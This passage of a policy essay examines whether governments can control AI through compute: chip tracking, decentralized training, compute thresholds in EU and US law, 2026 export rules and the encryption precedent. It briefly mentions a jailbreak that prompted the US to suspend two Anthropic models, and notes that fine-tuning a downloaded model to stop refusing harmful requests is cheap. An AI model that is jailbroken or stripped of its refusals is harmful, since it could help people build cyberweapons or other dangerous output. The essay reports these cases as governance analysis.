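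Compute is harder to measure in practice than in principle. The European, American and British rules that Ansari reviewed all rely on developers to report their own compute truthfully. An H100, NVIDIA's standard data-center chip of 2023, already counts its operations, but NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging, and a determined owner could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a trustworthy meter, which would then take four more years to become widespread. Ansari thinks the meter needn't be tamper-proof, as long as an inspector could tell afterwards that someone had tampered with it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that countries could check compliance with many possible agreements without speculative technology.

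Smuggling limits how far governments can control who gets advanced AI chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter controls, estimates that 140,000 of these chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were smuggled into China in 2024. US export rules still made the chips harder to get there and probably more expensive.

### Who makes the chips and who holds them

One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which print the circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. A handful of suppliers make the fast memory that AI chips need. Barnett thinks tracking new chips at the factory is much easier than finding those already sold. Somebody might invent a way to make AI chips without enormous factories,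 but new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

Chips designed by NVIDIA provide over 60% of the total computing capacity of AI chips, and this total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI estimates quoted in DeLong (2026), *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips, but most designers other than NVIDIA and AMD keep their chips and rent out access to them. *Report Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* therefore concludes that the US government could register chips at manufacture by working with two or three companies.

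The world's stock of AI chips had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that these chips together need over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes. If the stock has kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it is now around 45 million H100 equivalents.

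A few cloud companies hold much of the computing hardware used for AI, and even leading developers have rented from them. In Epoch AI's data up to mid-2024, OpenAI rented from Microsoft, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers, which their owners could declare to a government. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, has made a similar estimate for Plan A, its proposed agreement between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group thinks the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips because the data centers are so large and companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC have sales records.

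The remaining 1.5% of 15 million is 225,000. That many H100s, running together at 40% of their peak speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. So even very good tracking can't guarantee that nobody will secretly repeat the largest training runs of 2025.

Tracking can keep a secret project far behind the open ones. In the comments on Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the Plan A team wrote that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the agreement. The team's best guess was a 10% chance that such a project would build an AI better than top human experts, undetected, before 2040. It put the chance that the agreement itself would fail by then at about 50%. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favorable review, objects that the case against covert projects depends heavily on plausible but uncertain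 guesses about how much compute one would need. The objection is fair, because if the previous sections are right, nobody knows that amount to within a factor of ten.

### Whether AI has a bottleneck like uranium

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", claimed in 2026 that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, however, has an appendix on the analogy between compute and uranium. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the analogy holds for making a new leading model but fails for almost everything that happens afterwards.

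Training a new leading model has a physical bottleneck because it requires tens of thousands of chips, and one company makes nine-tenths of the best ones. The supply of these chips is more concentrated than that of uranium ore, which is found in many countries.

But uranium is easier to control than AI chips, for three reasons. Each bomb needs its own uranium, whereas a trained model can be downloaded and copied without the chips that trained it. Physics sets how much uranium a bomb needs, and sixty years of research by would-be nuclear powers have not reduced that to a very small amount, while the compute needed for a given AI ability falls at least severalfold a year. Private citizens also have no everyday use for highly enriched uranium, but an AI chip that could help to train a dangerous model is mostly used for ordinary tasks such as answering customers' questions or filtering spam.

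Kapoor and Narayanan are right about any model whose weights are public if they mean that governments can't stop a known ability from spreading by guarding a physical material. In time they will be right about training too. But they are wrong today if they mean that nothing physical prevents an individual from building his own frontier model.

Supporters of compute governance concede much of this. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues write in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that better algorithms and chips will make any given level of ability harder to detect and control. They also note that hardware controls work poorly against specialized models. AlphaFold 2 took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, and a limit that low would catch many harmless systems, as would a limit aimed at Puri's small models.

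### Phones, laptops and gaming cards

If governments control the specialized chips, someone might train AI on ordinary ones instead. The AI Futures Project considers this in *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A, and estimates that a single frontier training run would need about 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, gives this figure in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* and concludes that even the Chinese government could not secretly enlist so many devices.

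Alexander doesn't give the calculation, but rough arithmetic leads to a similar result. If six billion phones and computers are in use, 5 to 10% of them is 300 to 600 million, or 3,000 to 6,000 devices for each of the 100,000 H100s they have to replace. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second and an ordinary phone perhaps 10^12, so a thousand phones would match it in theory. The remaining factor of 3 to 6 has to make up for slow connections, small memories and the hours when the owner is using the phone or the battery is flat.

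Carmack thought slow connections might cut the combined speed of a million linked phones to a thousandth of its full value. If the same loss applied to all six billion devices, they would do the work of only 6,000 H100s, which is too few for a frontier training run.

But the estimate is less reassuring than it looks because it averages over very unequal devices. A good gaming card that sustains 10^14 operations a second does about a quarter of the arithmetic of an H100 running at 40% of its peak. By that measure, 400,000 gaming cards could replace 100,000 H100s, and that is well under 0.01% of the number of phones and computers in the world. Epoch AI's count of NVIDIA's AI chips excludes gaming cards, so they are in addition to the 15 million.

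Memory and communication are bigger obstacles for gaming cards than arithmetic. Each card has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for an H100, and lacks the fast links that let thousands of data-center chips exchange results constantly. Putting 400,000 of them in one building would create a conspicuous data center that needed about 200 megawatts. If the cards stayed in their owners' homes, the organizer would have to recruit several hundred thousand people and send all data between the cards over the internet.

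Consumer hardware will keep improving, though more slowly than AI chips. At current growth rates, Alexander writes, the world's total will double by the mid-2030s. Plan A holds that governments should act once the total doubles, either by capping production through tradable permits or by having manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. Nobody would need a license for a laptop, but laptops might cost more.

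### Training over the internet

Ordinary training is hard to spread across distant sites because the chips must synchronize after every step. For example, several groups of chips in different cities might each hold a full copy of a model with 10 billion parameters. Each group processes different text and calculates how its copy should change. The groups then combine their changes, so that all copies stay identical, before starting the next step. At two bytes per parameter, each group has to send 20 gigabytes per step, which takes 27 minutes over a connection of 100 megabits per second. If the calculation takes ten seconds, the chips are idle more than 99% of the time.

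Newer methods let the copies differ for a while. In one called DiLoCo, each group trains alone for perhaps 500 steps before sharing the total change to its copy. The organizer's software averages these changes, updates the model, and sends everybody the new version. In the example, a group would work for 83 minutes between exchanges of 27 minutes, so its chips would be busy three-quarters of the time. Compressing the changes before sending them shortens the wait further. Together these techniques can cut the traffic a thousandfold or more. But the copies drift apart while they train alone, and if the organizer waits too long between exchanges, some of the work is wasted.

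Kryś (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguishes distributed from decentralized training. In distributed training, one company spreads a training run over several of its own sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. This is a minor problem for a regulator, who can still find the company and each of its data centers. Decentralized training, in which many separate parties contribute chips, is the serious challenge because there may be no large site to inspect and no single owner to order to stop.

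Decentralized training has so far remained small. INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect organized in 2024, had 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.06% of a run of 10^26 FLOP. The leading runs of 2024 were smaller than 10^26 FLOP, so INTELLECT-1's share of the frontier at the time was somewhat more than 0.06%. By mid-2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralized run had reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it still used specialized AI chips, spread across different locations. These are only two rough data points, but they suggest that decentralized runs have grown about as fast as frontier runs.

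Limited funding may be part of the reason. The six prominent startups in the field that Kryś lists had raised about $146 million in total by mid-2025, less than a large company spends to develop one leading model.

If decentralized training runs stay at a constant fraction of the size of frontier runs, they will still grow as frontier runs grow. And if better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, a decentralized run a thousandth the size of a 2025 frontier run would match its results in a little over six years without any more chips, provided the savings apply at that size. Decentralized training could therefore let a group without a large data center reach, after some years, a level of ability that governments had hoped to prevent, though it isn't on course to overtake the leading companies.

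Regulators could restrict training by limiting memory. Beam's saved training state is about 15 bytes per parameter. At that rate, each group in the example needs 150 gigabytes, or five large gaming cards. For a model the size of Beam, each group would need nearly a hundred H100s just to hold a copy. Barnett mentions a proposal to limit the total memory of any cluster that escapes monitoring, which would keep such groups from holding a large model. Engineers can divide one model among several sites, but the sites then have to communicate much more.

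If a memory limit were not enough, Barnett suggests lowering the size at which a cluster needs monitoring, asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic, or having intelligence agencies search for clusters. Lowering the size would subject many more owners to monitoring, and checking traffic would mean monitoring the connections of people who have nothing to do with AI. Competent operators might also escape notice. However, a project that recruits thousands of volunteers has to advertise, which makes it visible to governments.

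### Why running a model is so much harder to control

All of this concerns training. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The difference comes mainly from the amount of text involved, since training on a token takes only about three times as much arithmetic as generating one. Someone would have to generate 71 trillion tokens with Beam to use as much compute as its pre-training did, which would take 195,000 years at a million tokens a day.

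Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 24 data-center chips to hold its weights, which is enough to run one copy. A company with 100,000 chips could run about 4,000 copies at once.

Control of large data centers therefore still limits how much work a model can do, even after its weights have leaked. Whether that helps depends on the harm. A criminal who wants expert advice on a weapon needs only one copy, while somebody who wants to replace a research laboratory with AI systems needs many copies and the chips to run them. Barnett still considers a model that could replace a laboratory especially dangerous, because people could find more efficient training methods just by running it, which would weaken every limit on training.

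Using more computing when a model runs can also partly replace training. A model may do better if it reasons for longer, or if the user has it make many attempts and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model had to answer at once, but perhaps only 10^24 if it could use more computing for each answer. The compute thresholds that Ansari surveys count only training, so they do not account for this.

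A government could regulate inference through the companies that sell it. Of the twenty methods Ansari examined for monitoring or restricting models in use, fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. But the methods work when the provider cooperates, and none was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. They also do little to control open-weight models that people run on their own machines, and there will be more of these machines. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) points out that millions of laptops and other devices already contain AI accelerators that sit idle most of the day, and urges the United States to use them.

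Barnett thinks governments should aim to prevent the training of dangerous models, because containing an existing one would require monitoring every small cluster able to run it. Controls on training are easier to enforce, but a single failure can be permanent.

### From 100,000 chips to one graphics card

How well hardware controls work depends mostly on how many chips a dangerous ability requires. Suppose governments agree that nobody should have a certain model, and that obtaining its abilities takes 100,000 H100s at first, then 1,000, then 8, and finally a single gaming card. The prices in the table assume $40,000 per H100, the figure Alexander uses, and the power figures come from dividing 10 gigawatts by 15 million chips.

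| Hardware needed | Price | Power | How many such sets exist | Instruments that still work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | $4 billion | 67 megawatts | 150 | Factory tracking, sales registration, data-center inspection |
| 1,000 H100s | $40 million | 670 kilowatts | 15,000 | Factory tracking, sales registration, inspection with gaps |
| 8 H100s | $320,000 | 5 kilowatts | nearly 2 million | Factory tracking and sales registration, mostly for new chips |
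| One gaming card | a few thousand dollars | half a kilowatt | many millions | None |

Premise 4 does not apply to projects that need 100,000 chips, because that many chips cost $4 billion and nobody spends that much on private tinkering. Inspectors can visit every relevant site, and the rules apply only to a few chip companies and some dozens of owners. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the necessary equipment would cost perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the price of each new data center. Alexander compares the rules to those for the sedative Xanax, whose makers and sellers must register and submit to inspection without anyone calling it a police state. He guesses that the rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries, ranked by how annoying their regulation is.

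Ordinary people would lose almost no privacy at this level, but the permits would limit liberty in another way, because whoever grants them decides who may build the most powerful technology of the time. Heim and colleagues warn that officials could abuse this power and that companies could capture the regulator. They recommend published rules, judicial review and protection for whistleblowers. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power without the parts that spread it.

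Owners of 1,000 chips include universities, hospitals and medium-sized companies, and a data center of that size uses no more electricity than a large shop. Inspectors could not visit 15,000 places often, so a government would have to rely on knowing where the chips went. It could require sellers to identify their buyers, and cloud companies to identify anyone who rents hundreds of chips for weeks. In January 2026, according to Alexander, the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to check the identities of their customers and their customers' customers, as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China.

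The controls would now have serious gaps. The chips smuggled into China in 2024 alone would be enough for 140 clusters of this size. Astral Codex Ten argues that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, countries that don't trust each other can no longer make a deal, because either could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Domestic rules could still cause delay and catch careless developers, which may be worth having, but university laboratories would have to explain their research to a government office before starting it.

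Eight chips fit in one server, which uses about as much power as an electric oven and rents for $24 an hour. To control access at this level, a government would have to register individual servers the way it registers cars, and cloud companies would have to check every hobbyist who rents one for an afternoon. Nearly all of these customers are harmless, so knowing their names wouldn't be enough, and someone would have to examine what they run. For privately owned servers, that would require either chips that report their owners' activity or searches of homes and offices.

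Registration would also miss the chips already sold. This problem would shrink with time, because an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, according to Epoch AI. A government could know where most working chips were within about six years of starting registration, but it would have to start before eight chips were enough to be dangerous.

Barnett says that governments probably couldn't control AI through compute at all if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Premise 4 would be true in that case. Millions of people own suitable GPUs, which use less power than a hair dryer, and shops kept no useful record of who bought them. Governments could order manufacturers to redesign future GPUs, but the old ones would keep working for years. Any serious attempt at enforcement would require software on every personal computer to monitor its owner, which is close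 to what Andreessen described, a world government watching every computer. Heim and colleagues propose exempting small-scale computing from controls, which in this case would also exempt the training of dangerous models.

How long this takes depends on how fast the need for compute falls. If it falls threefold each year, the requirement would drop from 100,000 H100s to 1,000 in about four years, to 8 in under nine, and to one gaming card in nearly twelve. If it falls tenfold each year, the requirement would reach those levels in two, four and a little under six years. These times are probably too short for the last steps, since many savings seem to disappear in small runs. Even so, they are worrying because a trustworthy on-chip meter would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. By then, the requirement would have fallen to between 15 and 240 H100s at the threefold rate.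 At the tenfold rate, the meters would arrive at about the time one gaming card was enough, or later.

A leak of a model's weights could skip most of these steps in a day. A model that took 100,000 chips to train belongs in the first row of the table only while its weights are secret. Once they are public, anyone with about two dozen chips can run it, and the government has only the weak and intrusive controls near the bottom of the table. A government that relies on counting chips therefore also has to keep the weights, a file of about a terabyte, from being stolen or published.

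## Whom existing laws reach

The main AI laws apply to companies that train very large models, exporters of advanced chips, and people who use AI to break some other law. None of these laws depends on who has the code. A student in Paris or San Francisco can copy microgpt, change it and train it without asking permission. Most of this regulation is therefore compatible with premise 4, which concerns what people do in private on ordinary hardware, but not with the conclusion that governments can't regulate advanced AI at all.

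### Laws with a compute threshold

The European Union, California and New York have each adopted a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of smaller general-purpose models, which start at about 10^23 FLOP in the Commission's 2025 guidelines, have lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data. A developer who releases the weights under a free license is exempt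 from some of the lighter duties but none of the heavier ones.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Who falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | More than 10^25 FLOP, or a decision by the Commission | Notify, test, reduce risks, protect weights, report incidents | Developers of smaller models, pure researchers, people who share a model non-commercially |
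| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties also require revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Everyone who trains with less |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Everyone who trains with less, and smaller companies |
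| US chip-export rules | Sending advanced chips to certain countries, or using them abroad to serve certain companies | Get a license and meet its conditions | Anyone who buys and uses chips inside the United States |

SB 53's fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to companies above the revenue limit. A smaller company that trained a model with 10^26 operations would have some duties, but the law sets no fine for neglecting them.

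The thresholds leave out some capable models. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Nemotron 3 Ultra's pre-training took 6.6 × 10^24, both well below the American threshold, although NVIDIA's revenue is far above $500 million. Beam may be just under the EU threshold. Its pre-training took only 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but the EU counts all compute meant to improve a model before release, including later training and the generation of artificial data. If Beam's chips had done arithmetic at the same rate during reinforcement learning as during pre-training, the total would be about 1.05 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The rate was probably lower, because generating text uses chips inefficiently.

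Under the European Commission's guidelines, people who modify somebody else's model take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used in the original training. For Kimi K2.5, that would be about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The five-hour fine-tuning run described earlier, on a single gaming card, used 1.8 × 10^18, about a millionth as much. Training a downloaded model to stop refusing harmful requests can take just as little compute, so the person who does it falls outside these rules.

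### The chip-export rules of 2026

US chip rules govern where the hardware goes. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, used to presume that it would refuse a license to sell advanced chips to China. In January 2026 it began reviewing applications case by case for NVIDIA's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

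An exporter may ship to China and Macau no more than half as many units of a chip as it ships to American customers, and these shipments may not delay any American order. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each batch. The buyer must check its own customers so that barred parties can't use the chips over the internet, and the application must list remote users in eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

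Scott Alexander mentioned these customer checks in his defense of chip regulation. They are conditions of a license to sell to China and Macau, so they don't affect an American who rents eight chips for an afternoon.

Under the January rule, a Chinese company could still rent chips in a third country without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to close this gap. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule took effect on November 19 and requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires a license to send such chips to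 Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, except to certain American-owned customers. The rule is too recent for anyone to know how well it works.

### How one letter withdrew two models

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out compulsory control of AI models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told several agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The order added that nothing in the section on this framework authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

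Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it turned off both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

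The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that the jailbreak could help make a working cyberweapon. He also said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak had found only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too.

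Late in June the department let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

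On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but kept it private. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished in mid-October and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

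The letter worked because Anthropic has an office, staff, revenue to lose and control of the servers that run its models. The government did not have to find any users, though Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. The length of the code and the number of people who understood the method made no difference.

The legal basis is less secure. Export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. But a customer who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that as a release, since the Bureau has previously said that potential access to a technology is not a release. The department might respond that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation. Rozenshtein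 found the authority plausible on its face but called for Congress to write proper standards. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe model releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

### Whether the same letter could work on a downloaded file

Rozenshtein calls model weights the cleanest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself. But under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the export regulations generally stop applying to software or technology once anyone has posted it on a public website without restrictions. The section makes exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine make a gun. The Commerce Department could presumably add an exception for weights, within the limits set by the constitutional protection of code.

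In January 2025, under the outgoing Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule that placed some closed models' weights under export control but exempted open ones. The department reasoned that the benefits of publishing open weights "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*. The Trump administration dropped the whole rule that May.

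An exception would not have helped much in June. The day after the letter, the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and run, and a day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to an analysis in Lawfare. The analysis calls these releases the market's reply, although Zhipu must have had its model ready before the letter arrived. The Commerce Department could have ordered American hosting sites to remove GLM-5.2, but it could not have turned off copies people had already downloaded.

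Export controls can work on software, since the letter took two models offline in an evening. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* therefore goes too far in arguing that they work only where there is a physical chokepoint, which software lacks. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) is closer to the evidence, arguing that they can still work for open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The best time to apply them is before publication, such as during the twelve days when Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro only through its own apps. Only China's government could have stepped in then.

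### Why thresholds spare individuals

Legislators chose compute thresholds partly to leave small developers alone. The fullest early defense is *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Matteo Pistillo and colleagues, published in the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*. They argue that training compute is a convenient trigger for regulation because it roughly tracks a model's ability, developers can estimate it before training, and an inspector can check it afterwards. Since leading models cost millions of dollars and usually need specialized hardware, a threshold can also cover them "without burdening small companies, academic institutions, and individual researchers".

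At $3 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, 10^25 FLOP costs about $21 million and 10^26 about $210 million. Hobbyists can't afford training runs of that size, so the laws haven't failed just because they don't cover hobbyists.

The most serious objection to compute thresholds is that they become outdated as training methods improve. Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to cover models as capable as the largest of 2025. If better methods cut the compute needed for those abilities by two-thirds each year, a developer could match them in 2026 with 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP and stay below the threshold.

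Pistillo and colleagues reply that regulators can revise the threshold. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament. California's Department of Technology is due to recommend changes to the state's definitions each year from 2027, but the legislature would have to pass them.

Repeated revision could eventually bring individuals under the law, which the reply leaves out. To keep covering the same abilities, the legislature would have to divide its threshold by three every year, and after ten years it would stand at about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP. One gaming card can perform that much computation in under seven months. If the savings in compute hold up in small training runs, then within about a decade a threshold can't both cover a fixed danger and exempt individuals. A threshold that rises with the frontier avoids this problem but covers only the strongest models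 of each year.

Another objection is that training-compute thresholds miss other ways to make a model more capable. The 30-billion-parameter model in the distillation example needed about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/50,000 of the EU threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed distillation by also covering models distilled from a frontier model using more than $5 million of compute. That would cover a company spending that much but not a hobbyist with a few thousand dollars. Extra computing during use is harder to include, since nobody knows before release how long users will let a model reason.

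Pistillo and colleagues accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk, and want regulators to use the threshold only as a first filter for deciding whose models to examine more closely. This deals well with the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, since testing can clear them, but less well with the complaint that it misses dangerous ones, because nobody tests the models below it. The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

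Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks instead of a measure of compute. A direct test doesn't become outdated as training gets cheaper. But it requires a model that already exists and a developer willing to hand it over, so it can't detect a model that somebody is training in secret.

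### Rules about what people do

Other laws apply to what people do, whether they use a data center or a downloaded file. Section 4 of the June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into a computer, under existing laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. These laws have no compute threshold, and prosecutors needn't prove who trained the model.

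Some evidence suggests that such laws reach individuals. In May 2024 federal prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, of Wisconsin, with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to make obscene images of children. No company could have cut off his access to the model. According to the Justice Department, the case began after Instagram reported his account, which he had allegedly used to send such images to a boy. A judge later dismissed the charge of possessing the images at home, on constitutional grounds, but let the charges of producing and distributing them proceed. The ruling gives Premise 4 some legal support, but only for what stays private.

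In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in an AI imitation of President Biden's voice, urging them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, was easy to find and settled within months for $1 million. The case against Kramer took longer and partly failed, as a jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in 2025.

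Both men attracted attention by contacting other people. We can't infer from two cases how many offenders go uncaught or how many people the law deters. A careful criminal who runs a model at home also leaves fewer traces than one who uses a company's service.

Civil liability depends even more on having someone to sue. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that an American court could treat a large amount of training compute as evidence that the developer should have foreseen the harm, which would again apply mainly to large companies. A new EU directive on product liability covers software, including AI, placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and does not require an injured person to prove that the maker was careless. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so it covers a company that builds a model into a product but not a hobbyist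 who shares the same model. Few individuals could pay for the damage from a disaster, even if they were liable.

Duties on intermediaries such as cloud companies may do more. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes President Biden's 2023 executive order, which called for cloud companies to check whether foreign customers were using American data centers to train AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The checks in the 2026 chip rules concern China and a few other countries. None of these rules requires a cloud company to ask an ordinary American customer what a rented server is for.

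Hosting sites have firmer duties for harmful content than for models. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act of 2025 has required American platforms to remove an intimate image, including one made with AI, within 48 hours after the person in it reports that it appeared without consent. Removal helps the victim whichever model produced the image, but it leaves the model online.

A few governments have gone further and made certain files illegal in themselves. The American export rule on gun files applies to anyone who posts one, and Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in 2025, included an offence of possessing an AI model designed to produce sexual images of children. Such a law applies even to an individual who has downloaded a file and has no customers. The police still need a reason to search the computer, usually a tip, a payment or something the owner sent to someone else.

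## Whether code and research can be restricted

Premise 4 is that governments can't control what people do with public information at an acceptable cost. It is most plausible for code and research papers, which are free to copy and which American courts partly protect as speech. The main precedent for restricting AI code is the United States' attempt in the 1990s to stop short, useful encryption programs from spreading.

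### The encryption dispute of the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, and anyone exporting it needed a State Department license. Companies could usually export only programs with 40-bit keys. There are about a trillion such keys, few enough that in 1995 a French researcher used about 120 computers to break a message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days.

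In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Copies soon spread over the internet to other countries. Customs officials opened a criminal investigation in 1993 into whether he had exported a munition, and prosecutors dropped it three years later without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the human-readable form of the program, as a book. The export rules did not cover books, so volunteers in Europe could later scan a printed edition and rebuild the program legally. Protesters wore T-shirts showing the code for RSA, an encryption algorithm that fits in a few lines.

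Two academics challenged the controls in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed an arms-export license. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed and called the licensing system an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before speaking. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. He lost at first, but in 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

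These rulings did not fully settle whether the government can restrict code. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear Bernstein's case, but never decided it. The Sixth Circuit accepted that national security might justify some controls, and sent Junger's case back to the lower court. The government eased its controls mostly by choice. In 1996, President Clinton moved most encryption from the arms list to the Commerce Department's milder rules, and in January 2000 the department began letting people publish encryption source code online if they notified the government.

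Opponents and supporters of AI restrictions both cite this episode. In a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan treat it as a warning, since encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the same controls as a precedent for containing research, because they held back the private development and use of cryptography until 1996. Both are partly right. For years the rules kept strong encryption out of the mass-market software that American companies sold abroad, but they didn't keep PGP from anyone who looked for it.

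### A ban on code that courts upheld

A year after Junger's victory, another appeals court upheld a ban on a program. Film studios encrypted their DVDs to prevent copying. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, released DeCSS, a short program that removed the encryption. Eric Corley posted it on the website of his hacker magazine, *2600*. The studios sued Corley under a 1998 federal law that forbids distributing tools for getting around copy protection.

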